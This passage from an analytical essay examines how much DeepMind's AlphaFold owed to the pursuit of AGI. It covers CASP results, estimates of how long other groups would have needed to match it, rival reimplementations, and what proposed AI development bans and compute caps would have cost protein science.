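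Little of this required an interest in AGI. A drug company or a public institute could set one measurable goal, keep 20 people on it for years and tolerate months without progress. However, Hassabis learned to expect such plateaus through his work on DeepMind's AGI programme, and someone without that experience might have given up during the first one. That counts in the laboratory's favour, though engineers also learn patience from projects unrelated to AGI.

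### Sorting the ingredients

The table below assigns each ingredient to whichever of four origins seems to have mattered most. "Record" means published papers or first-hand accounts establish the origin. "Judgement" means a reasonable person could assign the ingredient to a different origin.

The design of AlphaFold 2's network is the hardest entry to place and probably the most important. Its inventors combined published deep learning techniques with knowledge of proteins that Jumper had acquired before he joined DeepMind. I have put it under the industrial laboratory because DeepMind brought these people together and gave them two years to experiment. A defender of general-AI laboratories would say that only a laboratory with DeepMind's ambitions would have assembled such a team. If that's true, the entry belongs under the AGI aim, and the table is much more favourable to vindication.

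| Ingredient | Main origin | Record or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's decision to back a protein project in 2016 | AGI aim | Judgement. AlphaGo raised his confidence, but his interest in proteins was older. |
| A supply of generalist researchers | AGI aim | Judgement. High salaries may have attracted many of them. |
| Work and advice from AlphaGo's authors | AGI aim | Record that they took part; judgement that it mattered. |
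| Image-recognition networks, attention, and training on hidden or self-generated data | General deep learning research | Record. Much of it came from outside DeepMind. |
| Predicting distances instead of contacts | General deep learning research | Judgement. Xu reached a similar idea independently. |
| The design of AlphaFold 2's network | Well-run industrial laboratory | Judgement, and the most disputable entry. |
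| Specialised chips | Well-run industrial laboratory | Record that Google designed them; judgement that the AGI aim deserves no credit for DeepMind's access. |
| One measurable goal, a stable team of about 20, and alternating modes of work | Well-run industrial laboratory | Record that DeepMind worked this way; judgement that the AGI aim was unnecessary. |
| The Protein Data Bank and the sequence databases | Publicly funded biology | Record. |
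| Coevolution and the first deep networks for predicting contacts | Publicly funded biology | Judgement. The work was academic, but Xu's institute has a private endowment. |
| CASP's blind test | Publicly funded biology | Record. An American government institute funds its organisers. |
| Expertise in proteins from Jumper, Tunyasuvunakool and Jones | Publicly funded biology | Judgement. Jumper also learned at a private laboratory. |

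## Would another group have solved the problem, and when?

Researchers outside DeepMind knew most of AlphaFold's ingredients, so another group could in principle have combined them. How much difference DeepMind made depends on how long that would have taken. At CASP, DeepMind and its rivals predicted the structures of the same proteins at the same time, which gives a better comparison than historians of science usually have. How quickly those rivals later reproduced DeepMind's results is also evidence, though of a different kind.

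### A modest lead in 2018

According to Kahn, AlphaFold made the best prediction for 25 of the 43 hardest proteins at CASP13, and the next team did so for three. These counts don't measure the margins, which could have been small.

In *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2019), CASP's organisers Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues report that DeepMind had the most accurate results overall in the 2018 round, but that many of its rivals had also improved a great deal. When they averaged the scores of the six best groups on each target, the gain over earlier rounds was almost as large as for the single best predictions. Several groups could predict which amino acids touch with about 70 per cent precision, up from a best of 47 per cent in 2016. Hou and colleagues, whose program also predicted distances, came third out of 98. Moult told Durrani that DeepMind's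 result was a surprise, "but not one that blew your socks off".

Mohammed AlQuraishi, who had entered a program of his own that did badly, tried to measure AlphaFold's lead in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018). He calculated the average rise per round in the best score on the hardest proteins between 2012 and 2016. AlphaFold had improved on the 2016 result by about 1.8 times that amount, and the runner-up, an automatic program from Yang Zhang's group, by almost exactly that amount. He advised readers to take this with "a mountainful of salt" because the average rests on so few rounds. He also pointed out that academic groups had made a jump of similar size between 2014 and 2016, which hardly any newspapers reported.

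AlQuraishi thought DeepMind's rivals already had most of what they needed, but in separate laboratories. Xu's program predicted distances, but kept only the most likely distance for each pair of amino acids and used a fairly simple method to turn these distances into a shape. Zhang's program predicted only contacts, but had a much more sophisticated method for building the shape. A combination of the two might have rivalled the first AlphaFold, and AlQuraishi guessed that without DeepMind the field would have reached that accuracy at CASP14. He called the idea highly speculative. If he was right, DeepMind brought this level of accuracy forward by about two years.

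### A much larger lead in 2020

AlphaFold 2 led the other groups at CASP14 by a very large margin. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021), by a group that helped to assess the round, gives its median GDT across all targets as 92.4. The organisers' overview, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), doesn't state the median but is consistent with it, and reports that other groups scored higher than AlphaFold 2 on only four of 96 targets.

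In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), AlQuraishi counted AlphaFold 2 as the best on 88 of 97 targets. Other counts differ slightly, possibly because the program made only 93 predictions. He recalled that the leading groups had usually performed about equally well, and that even the first AlphaFold had been best on only about a third of targets.

The review *Protein Structure Prediction* compares the leading programs on 87 of the CASP14 targets. It uses the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is another measure of how closely a predicted shape matches the measured one.

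| Program | All 87 targets | 22 easiest | 23 hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Baker group | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Feig group | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Zhang group's server | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.56 |

The rivals were fairly close to AlphaFold 2 on the easiest proteins, for which programs had a similar, already measured structure to use as a template. On the hardest proteins, which had no such template, AlphaFold 2 led the Baker group by 0.23. Its GDT score on these proteins was usually above 80, while the next-best prediction usually scored below 60. Predictions in that lower range generally get the overall fold right but many of the details wrong.

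The results were so lopsided that the assessors wondered about fraud. They knew the program only as group 427 when they met in August 2020, and one of them said that "either this group is close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". Moult arranged a test in which leaked data could not have helped. Andrei Lupas, a biologist at a Max Planck institute in Germany, had been unable for almost a decade to work out part of one protein from his X-ray data. He told Kahn that with AlphaFold 2's prediction as a guide, the correct structure "just fell out within half an hour".

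There is less evidence of how the rest of the field scored. Kahn reports that on a target of median difficulty, the best prediction from any other competitor averaged 75 GDT, up 10 points in two years. Kryshtafovych and colleagues graph the other groups' improvement but don't put those numbers on the graph. The Baker group's average TM-score of 0.74 suggests that 75 is about right, although the two scales are not interchangeable.

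### Extending the trend

By a rough estimate from these figures, the other groups would have reached AlphaFold 2's level in spring 2024. In late 2020 they were 92 − 75 = 17 points behind. They had gained 10 points in two years, or 5 a year, and at that rate would have needed 17 ÷ 5 = 3.4 years to catch up. This would have become known at the end of 2024, when CASP announced the results of its sixteenth round.

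The estimated date depends heavily on the assumed rate of progress. At 2.5 points a year, the field would have taken 6.8 years, until autumn 2027, to close the gap.

Both calculations start from a field that had already learned from DeepMind. Kahn says that many academics took up deep learning because of AlphaFold's success in 2018, so DeepMind deserves credit for some of those 10 points. The table adds a purely illustrative case in which, without the first AlphaFold, the other groups reach 70 in 2020 instead of 75.

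| Other groups' score in 2020 | Gain per year | Years to reach 92 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5 points | 3.4 | Spring 2024 |
| 75 | 2.5 points | 6.8 | Autumn 2027 |
| 70 | 5 points | 4.4 | Spring 2025 |
| 70 | 2.5 points | 8.8 | Autumn 2029 |

The scores allow only a rough comparison. The 92 is AlphaFold 2's median over all its targets, while the 75 is for targets of median difficulty and uses the best prediction from any other group, so no single rival necessarily scored 75. The 10-point gain is also uncertain because CASP uses new proteins each time. AlQuraishi reports that the organisers found the 2020 targets harder than those of the previous few rounds. If so, the raw scores understate the other groups' improvement.

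The bigger problem is that progress in this field has been uneven. The precision of contact prediction stayed at around 20 per cent for about 14 years up to 2014, then rose sharply. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*, whose figures differ slightly from the organisers', puts the best group at 26.7 per cent in 2014 and 74.4 per cent in 2018. A straight line through those two points gives about 98 per cent for 2020, but the best group reached only 75.1. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suspect that the most creative people had moved on to predicting distances, so the plateau may not mean that the problem had become harder. Even so, a forecaster who extrapolated the trend in 2014 or 2018 would have been badly wrong.

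GDT also has a practical ceiling, because the measured structures contain errors. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, a paper on the 2024 round, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues found no further rise in the share of single proteins predicted to within one ångström. They take this as a sign that predictions have reached the limit of experimental accuracy. If the field had approached that limit gradually, the last ten points might have taken longer to gain than the ten before.

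AlQuraishi's own forecasts provide a check that doesn't rely on straight-line extrapolation. After CASP13, he expected the field to predict the overall shape of most proteins correctly by 2022, with a median GDT between 70 and 90. He didn't expect scores above 90 for most targets until the late 2020s. Judging by the runner-up at CASP14, he thought the 2022 forecast had been about right for everyone except DeepMind. If the late-2020s forecast was also right, AlphaFold 2 came seven to nine years early, which is towards the slow end of the table.

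AlQuraishi's forecast assumed that DeepMind would keep competing, so it may have been too optimistic for a world without DeepMind. But he concluded in 2020 that the problem had been easier in some ways than experts thought. If so, it was easier for everyone, and another group might also have beaten his forecast.

Evidence from after 30 November 2020 cannot settle whether or when another group would have solved the problem on its own. By then every group in the field knew that a neural network could reach experimental accuracy and roughly what kind of network had done it.

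### Why universities and drug companies were beaten

In 2018 DeepMind had about ten people working on proteins. AlQuraishi estimated that dozens of academic groups, with perhaps a few hundred researchers in total, were working on the same problem. He called their defeat an indictment of academic science.

AlQuraishi put much of the blame on secrecy. Protein research groups tended to withhold their discoveries until the next CASP results were out, whereas machine-learning researchers share ideas every few months and can build on one another's work much faster. Protein researchers kept rediscovering what somebody else already knew, and so Xu and Zhang each ended up with half of a better program. DeepMind's team could presumably share everything within days. Universities also employed almost no professional software engineers at competitive salaries, and AlQuraishi thought that scaling up the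 training was largely an engineering job.

Protein structures matter far more to drug companies' business than to Alphabet's, and for some families of proteins the companies' private collections of crystal structures rival the PDB in size. AlQuraishi complained that they had nevertheless spent practically nothing on prediction methods, because their researchers concentrated on individual drugs. He said he was well connected in the industry and had seen no sign of a secret program. So the companies with the most obvious commercial reason to do what DeepMind did were not trying, and without DeepMind, neither Pfizer nor Novartis would have solved the problem a year or two later.

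In his second essay, AlQuraishi gave credit first to the people on the AlphaFold team. He thought a different team, even inside DeepMind, would probably have had a different result. "In this most important sense, it is not about DeepMind at all," he wrote. He next credited the way DeepMind organised them, with little administration and a shared goal. The team's CASP14 abstract listed 18 joint first authors, an arrangement that would do little for a young academic's reputation.

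He wrote both essays within days or weeks of losing to DeepMind, and he knew the company only from outside. But CASP's organisers reached much the same view. Kryshtafovych and colleagues thought the other teams' combined pool of staff and computing power in 2020 "likely far exceeds DeepMind's", but that it was split among competing groups. They blamed this partly on funding, particularly in the United States, and urged funders to reconsider how they support such work.

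Fragmentation slowed progress, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the same secretive, understaffed groups improved rapidly between 2014 and 2018. Fragmentation probably mattered more for AlphaFold 2 than for its predecessor, because AlphaFold 2 depended on several new ideas working together in one network. Other researchers were already pursuing some of these ideas, but nobody had combined them all. AlQuraishi had tried to predict structure directly from sequence, and he had also spent two years on networks that handle rotated shapes consistently, as AlphaFold 2's structure module does. The computing these networks required had slowed him down, and he found it "a bit painful to get scooped".

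AGI is not part of any of these explanations. Still, in 2020 no other organisation seems to have offered a team the same conditions for working on this problem.

AlQuraishi's emphasis on people also makes it harder to say what would have happened if DeepMind had never taken up proteins, since other groups could have hired the same researchers. Jumper would quite possibly have gone on working on proteins, perhaps at a university or a drug company. He would have had different colleagues and probably less computing power, but some of what he contributed to AlphaFold 2 would have gone to another group.

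### How quickly others caught up

DeepMind's rivals have copied its work several times. After CASP13, DeepMind took many months to publish its full methods and did not release its code in time for others to use it. By CASP14, according to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, other groups had still far outperformed the first AlphaFold. Even the automatic servers, which have 72 hours per protein and no human help, had roughly matched it, and some were open to the public.

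AlphaFold 2 was harder to copy, and DeepMind said less about it at first. AlQuraishi complained that its presentation at the CASP14 conference "barely resembled a methods talk", whereas two years earlier DeepMind had given enough detail for many groups to start reproducing its results immediately. But according to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, the talk did identify the main changes, including the use of attention and a network that produced the coordinates itself. AlQuraishi also worked out from the slides that the program kept returning to the full alignment. A specialist could learn a lot from this about where to look, even without knowing the details.

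David Baker's laboratory had been using Rosetta to predict structures since the 1990s. Baker told Durrani that some senior academics reacted to AlphaFold 2 with "gloom and doom", but he was excited. For several months it was unclear whether DeepMind would release its code, and Minkyung Baek, a postdoctoral researcher in the laboratory, didn't wait to find out. She wanted a program that she and her colleagues understood well enough to adapt for designing new proteins, so she borrowed what she could from how AlphaFold 2 took in data and handled spatial information.

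Baek and her co-authors published RoseTTAFold in July 2021, less than eight months after the CASP14 results and in the same month as DeepMind's paper. They also put the program on a public server. Its accuracy was close to AlphaFold 2's. Kryshtafovych and colleagues call it "similar", while Durrani says only that it came close, which is nearer to what Baek's team claimed.

The Baker group's copy is the most informative because CASP had assessed the group the year before. In summer 2020 it ranked second, far behind DeepMind. A year later it had nearly caught up without acquiring anything like Google's resources, because its members now knew roughly what to build. A shortage of computers or staff therefore can't have been their main obstacle. This weakens the idea that DeepMind won by outspending everyone, but strengthens DeepMind's claim to have supplied ideas that others lacked.

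Later copies had much more information about AlphaFold 2 to work from. In 2022, AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University and collaborators released OpenFold, which reimplemented AlphaFold 2 from the published methods and matched its accuracy. OpenFold also included the training code, which DeepMind had not released. Meta's ESMFold, released the same year, used a language model trained on protein sequences instead of an alignment of related proteins, which made it much faster but less accurate on average. It also reused parts of AlphaFold 2's design, so it was not an independent solution.

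The pattern repeated with AlphaFold 3. DeepMind published a description in May 2024 and released the code for running it that November, with the trained network available to academics on request. A start-up had already released Chai-1 in September, with accuracy close to AlphaFold 3's on several tests. MIT researchers released Boltz-1 in November and allowed anyone to use it, including companies. Scientific American reported in August 2026 that independent groups had both reproduced and extended AlphaFold 3.

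### Copying, discovering and giving away

The speed of these copies is very strong evidence that many groups can reproduce a result once DeepMind has demonstrated it. The groups took about two years to reproduce the first AlphaFold, and less than one for AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3. If DeepMind had closed in 2021, biologists would still have had a program of nearly the same quality.

Other groups' success after AlphaFold 2 doesn't show that they would soon have found the solution by themselves. AlQuraishi distinguishes engineering problems from scientific ones. In an engineering problem, he says, competent people know which pieces they need, even if the work is hard and expensive. In a scientific problem, nobody knows the route or whether there is one, so it may take a year or a century. Before CASP14, predicting structures to experimental accuracy was a scientific problem, and he thinks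 AlphaFold 2 turned most of what remained into engineering. Baek started after that change, so we can infer little from her success about how long she would have needed to solve the scientific problem herself.

The state of the field in 2020 suggests that, without DeepMind, the discovery would have been delayed by years rather than decades. Deep learning had already transformed the field before DeepMind arrived. Other groups were working on several of AlphaFold 2's ideas, and attention was spreading through machine learning so quickly that protein researchers would surely have tried it. A delay of three to nine years, the range in the table, seems reasonable. The estimate could be as low as two years if other groups were about to combine these ideas. The long stagnation before 2014 could support an estimate of more than ten years, but anyone making that case would have to explain why the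 field would stall again just as its new methods were working.

The advance might also have come in smaller steps. AlQuraishi imagined the same research spread over ten years and several laboratories, which would have published many ideas along the way, including some useful for other problems. Because DeepMind moved so quickly, everyone else saw one polished solution and had less reason to look for others. He considered this a real loss, but said he would still rather have AlphaFold 2.

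Besides finding the method, DeepMind predicted some 200 million protein structures and gave them away, which required a faster program and a great deal of computing. AlQuraishi, citing Hassabis, reports that at CASP14 AlphaFold 2 used between 5 and 40 graphics processors for hours or days on each protein. Suppose it needed only five processors for five hours. Then 200 million proteins would take 5 billion processor-hours, or about 570,000 years on a single processor. If DeepMind cut this to ten minutes per protein on one processor, the total would fall to about 33 million hours, which 3,800 processors could finish in a year. Both of these timings are invented, but they illustrate why a university group with a good program could not have done the same. A large technology company could have, and so could a national computing centre with enough time to spare.

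In November 2022, Meta released more than 600 million structures that it had predicted with ESMFold, mostly for proteins from microbes. They were less reliable than AlphaFold's, and Meta relied on DeepMind's published design, but its release was even larger than DeepMind's and came only a few months later.

Willingness to share the program is harder to replace than computing power. When Kahn interviewed Hassabis in 2020, DeepMind had not decided how to release AlphaFold 2 and was considering a commercial product for drug companies. According to Scientific American, Hassabis's later decision to offer AlphaFold widely for free reportedly caused friction inside Google, because it brought prestige but little direct revenue. A drug company that had made the discovery first would have had a strong reason to keep it private, as drug companies do with many of their crystal structures. Baker's group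 would very probably have shared its program, since it put RoseTTAFold on a public server within months.

If an academic group had solved the problem first, biologists might have had to wait longer for a database covering nearly every known protein. They could still have submitted the proteins they cared about to a server, one at a time. Researchers who compare structures across thousands of species would have lost the most, because they need the whole collection at once.

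## What a tool-only regime would have allowed, and who would have paid

If DeepMind brought accurate protein structure prediction forward by several years, a law that stopped DeepMind would have made biologists wait those years for it. Whether a tool-only law would have stopped DeepMind depends on the wording, since campaigners have proposed different rules. The proposals below all took their present form long after AlphaFold 2. Applying them to DeepMind's work from 2016 to 2020 relies on hindsight, but it shows which of them the rejoinder counts against.

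### Four kinds of rule

The mildest rule would ban only superintelligence, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) defines as AI "vastly more capable than humans". In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates. AlphaGo was superhuman, but only at Go, and nothing else that DeepMind built in those years came close to the definition. DeepMind could also have kept its founding goal of AGI, because Hassabis defines AGI by human abilities, not superhuman ones.

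A fully drafted treaty is stricter. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Its first article also forbids states to "seek to develop" superintelligence, or to permit work that materially advances towards it. A prosecutor could have used that article against DeepMind's long-term plans, but hardly against a program that predicts protein shapes.

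A cap on training compute, such as Scher and colleagues' proposed ban on training runs above 10^24 operations, would very probably have allowed AlphaGo, attention-based networks and both AlphaFolds. Aguirre notes in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* that game-playing and scientific programs fall well within his own limits.

Aguirre would also ban a particular combination of properties. On the website of his essay, Keep The Future Human, he writes that systems with high levels of intelligence, generality and autonomy "must not be built until we can guarantee they are secure". He gives AlphaGo as an example of a system that is "capable but narrow and very controllable", and AlphaFold fits that description at least as well. Attention is a technique, so a ban on finished systems wouldn't cover it. Researchers at DeepMind could have gone on studying general-purpose networks as long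 as nobody combined all three properties in one system. The ban would therefore have allowed all of DeepMind's work of the period, but it would have prohibited the company's goal, which was roughly to build a system with that combination.

The strictest rule would allow only application-specific research. Nobody seems to have proposed exactly that, but Article 8 of Scher and colleagues' treaty comes close. Under it, application-specific work that does not advance general cognitive capabilities, such as drug discovery and materials science, is "permitted and encouraged". MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds scientific discovery in general to these examples. Article 8 restricts research into better methods for training general-purpose AI if they would bring systems much closer to superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computation needed to get there. An international body would sort restricted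 research into "controlled" work, which may continue under monitoring, and "banned" work, which nobody may do, fund, teach or publish.

A pure application-only rule would go further than this article and forbid all research on learning methods that has no particular use in view.

| Rule | AlphaGo | Attention-based networks | AlphaFold 1 | AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
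| Cap on training compute | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Ban on combining high capability, generality and autonomy | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Application-specific research only | Doubtful | Lawful for one use, doubtful as a general method | Lawful | Lawful, but perhaps without some of its parts |

### What the application-only rule would have cost

Read literally, a tool-only rule would have allowed AlphaGo, because playing Go is an application. A regulator might instead have considered DeepMind's motive. Hassabis told Kahn that games are "just a training ground", and DeepMind soon produced AlphaZero, which learned three games by one method and would have been harder to pass off as a program for any one of them. Losing AlphaGo would have done little harm to AlphaFold's design, because the protein team took so little from it. But the protein project might not have started,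 since AlphaGo's victory in Seoul convinced Hassabis that it was time to begin.

A tool-only regime would have allowed AlphaFold 1 unchanged. It was built specifically to predict protein structures, and the image-recognition design at its core had been public since 2015.

AlphaFold 2 is the difficult case because it uses attention, the mechanism at the core of the transformer, which Google introduced in 2017. Scher and colleagues use the transformer as their example of an advance that could wreck a treaty. They cite an estimate that it cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 7.2. Ordinary progress in algorithms cuts it by a factor of about 3 each year, so the transformer delivered about 1.8 years of progress (log 7.2 ÷ log 3) in one step. A regulator who had known this in 2017 would have wanted to ban the research, or at least to watch it closely.

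But the Google team presented the transformer as a better way to translate between languages, and translation is as specific an application as drug discovery. A regulator reading the paper in 2017 would very likely have allowed it. The rule would then not have hindered AlphaFold 2, but it would have failed at its purpose, because today's general-purpose language models descend from the same paper. To stop those models, the regulator would have had to foresee what the transformer could become and block it, which would have kept it from biologists too. Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that benign AI work is hard to distinguish from dangerous work.

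AlphaFold 2 used a training exercise from BERT, a Google language model designed to be trained once on a great deal of text and then adapted to many different tasks. That general purpose would probably have made BERT illegal under a pure application-only rule.

Without these ideas, AlphaFold 2 would most likely have arrived later or been less accurate. Jumper's remark that swapping in a transformer left accuracy "about the same" suggests that the standard design was not worth much by itself. But his team's network uses attention almost everywhere, and the team's tests removed individual parts of the design, a much smaller change than removing attention altogether. Protein researchers might also have lawfully developed something similar, because translation programs had been using an earlier form of attention since 2014.

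The rejoinder is strongest here. Scher and colleagues hope that limits on research will have "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", but AlphaFold 2 is good evidence against that, because it is a tool for biologists that drew on research into language. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and defend it on the grounds that better algorithms would otherwise undo any limit on the scale of training. Someone who shares their estimate of the danger could agree that the limits would have delayed AlphaFold 2 and still support them.

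Applying the rule starting in 2016 is also harsher than what they propose. If a treaty came into force now, the transformer would already be public, and protein researchers could go on using it. Only general methods not yet invented could be lost. Some of those would still appear, because applied researchers invent general methods too. Research on translation produced the transformer, and research on image recognition produced the network inside AlphaFold 1. A rule that let applied researchers publish their findings would preserve much of this work, but also much of the danger.

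Even permitted research might have become slower and less pleasant. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would allow American and Chinese auditors to work inside organisations that used to do AI research, or whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted ones. Inspectors could interview researchers in neighbouring fields and track where they work. DeepMind's protein team, which worked a few desks away from people who wanted to build AGI, would have been an obvious candidate for all these measures. The treaty would also restrict the design of more efficient AI chips, which could have covered the Google chips on which the team trained AlphaFold 2.

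### The bill for AlphaFold

A law that permits a project doesn't ensure that anyone will pay for it. DeepMind lost £470 million in 2018. Google paid it for help with products such as Google Maps and battery management on Android phones, and Alphabet covered the rest of its costs, according to Kahn. Alphabet could afford this because of its advertising revenue. The pursuit of AGI earned almost nothing in those years, so it can't have funded AlphaFold, but it may have been why Alphabet spent the money on DeepMind.

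AlphaFold probably accounted for a modest share of DeepMind's costs. The protein team eventually had about 20 members in a company of more than 1,000, or roughly 2 per cent. A very crude estimate of its cost is therefore 2 per cent of the 2018 loss, which is £9.4 million a year, or about £38 million over four years. This is too high in one respect, because the team was much smaller at the start. But it is too low in another, because the loss excludes spending covered by Google's payments, and protein researchers may have used more than their share of the computers. Even if the true figure was two or three times as large, a national research agency could have afforded it.

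The Protein Data Bank cost far more than DeepMind's team. Kahn's figure of $120,000 for one X-ray structure, multiplied by the 170,000 structures in the archive in 2020, gives $20.4 billion. That is closer to the cost of replacing the archive than to what laboratories spent over the decades, and they used other methods for some of the structures. Still, it is several hundred times the rough figure for DeepMind's team. Most of the money for the archive came from the public, so an account of who paid for AlphaFold should probably start with the taxpayers who funded crystallography.

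Alphabet supplied a relatively small sum on unusual terms. It let a team spend four years on a problem the team might not have solved, with no product at the end. Hassabis said in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026) that the resources and time to pursue deep scientific problems were one of the benefits of belonging to Google, and that AlphaFold was the best example.

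Alphabet gained prestige but little direct revenue from AlphaFold, which is why there was reportedly friction over giving it away. Moult told Scientific American that he thinks DeepMind still wanted the project because the result would be unambiguous, so success would "not only show the world but genuinely show themselves". This supports the rejoinder to some extent, because a laboratory with a grand theory about intelligence has a use for a spectacular demonstration that loses money, unlike an organisation that only wants protein structures.

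This is a fragile reason to fund science, though, because a company needs to demonstrate its methods only once, while biologists need somebody to maintain and improve the tool for as long as they use it. Hassabis told Fortune that commercial success is vital if Google is to keep offering AlphaFold for free. The terms of such an arrangement can also change. Perrigo reports that when Hassabis joined Google in 2014, he secured a pledge that DeepMind's technology would never be used for military purposes. Ten years later the pledge was gone, and Google was selling services that include DeepMind's AI to the US and Israeli militaries. Hassabis denies that he compromised and says the world has become more dangerous.

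### Did AGI bring in the money and the people?

Hassabis founded DeepMind to pursue AGI, which Perrigo calls his life's goal. If the law had banned that pursuit in 2010, he would presumably have done something else. He told Perrigo that he thinks of himself as a scientist first and an entrepreneur second, and that he starts companies mostly because it is the fastest way to get things done. He might therefore have run a large public institute for AI in science, but only if one had existed and moved quickly enough to suit him.

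The pursuit of AGI also explains why DeepMind sold itself to Google. Meta offered more money in 2014, according to Fortune. Hassabis says he knew he was in some ways selling too cheaply, but he chose Google because its enormous computing power would bring AGI closer. He told Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, that DeepMind might become Google's most important acquisition ever. Joining Google gave the team access to the chips that later trained AlphaFold 2.

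Google's motives are less clear. It paid a reported £400 million for a company with no products, whose best-known achievement was a program that played Atari games. It's hard to believe that a start-up promising only better predictions of protein structures would have fetched that price. But Google could have paid it for experts in deep learning, who were scarce and useful to the rest of the company, without caring much about AGI. Other rich people did take the aim of building AGI seriously. According to Fortune, the sale alarmed Elon Musk so much that he set up OpenAI with Sam Altman as a rival.

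The evidence about staff is weaker. Jumper joined to work on proteins, and high salaries may explain why the generalists joined just as well as the goal of building AGI does. Without asking them directly, nobody can say how many would have joined a purely scientific institute with the same pay and computers.

Of the milder rules, a ban on superintelligence alone would have left the attraction of AGI in place, while Aguirre's ban would have removed it, or at least postponed the goal until someone could guarantee its safety. If Aguirre's ban had begun in 2016, DeepMind's people and chips would already have been inside Google, and the laboratory would most likely have become smaller and concentrated on applications. If it had begun in 2010, DeepMind might never have existed. The rejoinder therefore has some force against Aguirre's ban too, even though the ban would have allowed AlphaFold and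 all its parts.

A good reply is that the pursuit of AGI now competes with narrow science for the same people and machines. Hassabis told Fortune that by 2023 even Google didn't have enough computing power for two frontier projects, and this was one of the main reasons it merged DeepMind with its other AI group, Google Brain, to work on the Gemini models. In 2016 a protein team could benefit from a general-AI laboratory's spare talent and chips, but a laboratory in a race has much less to spare. A ban on AGI would end the race, and many capable researchers would need other work.

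Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for employing AI researchers, mainly to keep them away from forbidden work. In 1994 the United States and other countries set up the International Science and Technology Center, which gave former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful research work so that they would not sell their skills. Money for a similar program could also pay for tools. People who had wanted to build AGI might not work as hard on proteins, although AlphaFold's generalists evidently did.

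### Other ways to pay for narrow science

Public grants are the obvious alternative. They paid for most of the Protein Data Bank, the research on coevolution and the CASP contest, so they can sustain scientific work for decades. They have been worse at keeping 20 people on one program, because they usually go to separate laboratories that compete. But agencies choose how to award money, and particle physicists have persuaded governments to pay for very large joint projects.

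Rich individuals can be more flexible. One of them founded D. E. Shaw Research, Jumper's former employer, which had experts in proteins and built its own supercomputers, called Anton, to simulate molecules atom by atom. By 2011 its researchers had simulated a dozen small proteins as they folded. This was a remarkable result, and it helps explain how proteins fold, which AlphaFold does not. But simulation was too slow to predict the shapes of millions of larger proteins. Shaw's laboratory had the patience and could easily have funded a four-year project with uncertain results. However, it had committed itself to physics, and the solution came from learning patterns in data. DeepMind's team also began with the wrong method, reinforcement learning, but had invested less in it and soon dropped it.

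Focused research organisations come closest to AlphaFold's team in design. They are non-profit start-ups with full-time staff, about five years' funding and a single job, such as building a tool or data set that no university department or company would build. One develops Lean, the proof-checking language in which AlphaProof writes its proofs. Protein prediction would have suited this model very well, with CASP to measure progress. But the first ones opened only around 2021, and none has yet had a success on AlphaFold's scale. Their fixed term could also be a problem, because DeepMind needed four years and a complete redesign, and a team that started a little more slowly would have run out of money just before the important result.

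Drug companies and their investors have the most to gain from better predictions. Hassabis's drug company, Isomorphic Labs, shows how much they will spend once the method works. By February 2026, according to Fortune, it had raised hundreds of millions of dollars, formed partnerships with Eli Lilly and Novartis, and begun 17 drug programmes. None of its drugs had yet reached human trials. Hassabis says that developing a drug takes ten years on average and succeeds about one time in ten, so Isomorphic's investors must be able to tolerate delay and failure.

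Isomorphic could therefore fund a project as long and uncertain as AlphaFold. But Hassabis calls AlphaFold the "proof point" that made the company possible, and he founded it only after AlphaFold 2 was finished. Investment that depended on AlphaFold's success could not have funded its development. Investors also expect to own the results. Isomorphic is developing further models to predict how potential drugs bind to proteins, and it has an obvious reason to keep the best of them private.

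Meta's handling of ESMFold is a reason to be wary of relying on any large technology company. Meta disbanded the team in 2023 during a round of cost-cutting, even though the project had already succeeded and the company had the money and computers to continue it. Several members left to found EvolutionaryScale. The team seems to have lacked a protector as senior as Hassabis was at DeepMind. This weakens the idea that AlphaFold needed only a rich parent company. It also suggests that AlphaFold was protected by one person's interest in science, and a general-AI laboratory may or may not have a leader with that interest.

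Aguirre proposes a national programme of AI for science, run jointly by the US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. It could have afforded AlphaFold many times over, but choosing the right team in 2016 would have been harder. DeepMind started with half a dozen machine-learning specialists who knew little about proteins, and a panel of expert reviewers would probably have preferred an established protein laboratory. The programme could have reduced this risk by funding several very different teams. On the rough figures above, ten teams the size of DeepMind's would have cost £94 million a year, a fifth of what DeepMind lost in 2018.

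## Do general systems continue AlphaFold's work or displace it?

Funding ten protein teams would be a bad investment if general systems were about to make them unnecessary. Hassabis and Kohli expect general AI to do across science what AlphaFold did for one problem, and DeepMind appeared to act on that expectation when it broke up the AlphaFold team. Defenders of general-AI laboratories can say that DeepMind had found better work for the team's members, while critics can say that a laboratory racing to build AGI will take people away from narrow science whenever it needs them.

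### The break-up of the AlphaFold team

According to The Decoder's account of a Financial Times story published on 29 July 2026, DeepMind had moved most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors to other work over the previous year. Some joined projects that use Google's Gemini models, some went to enzyme design, nuclear fusion or genomics, and others transferred to Isomorphic Labs. Nearly a quarter of the papers' full-time DeepMind authors had left the company.

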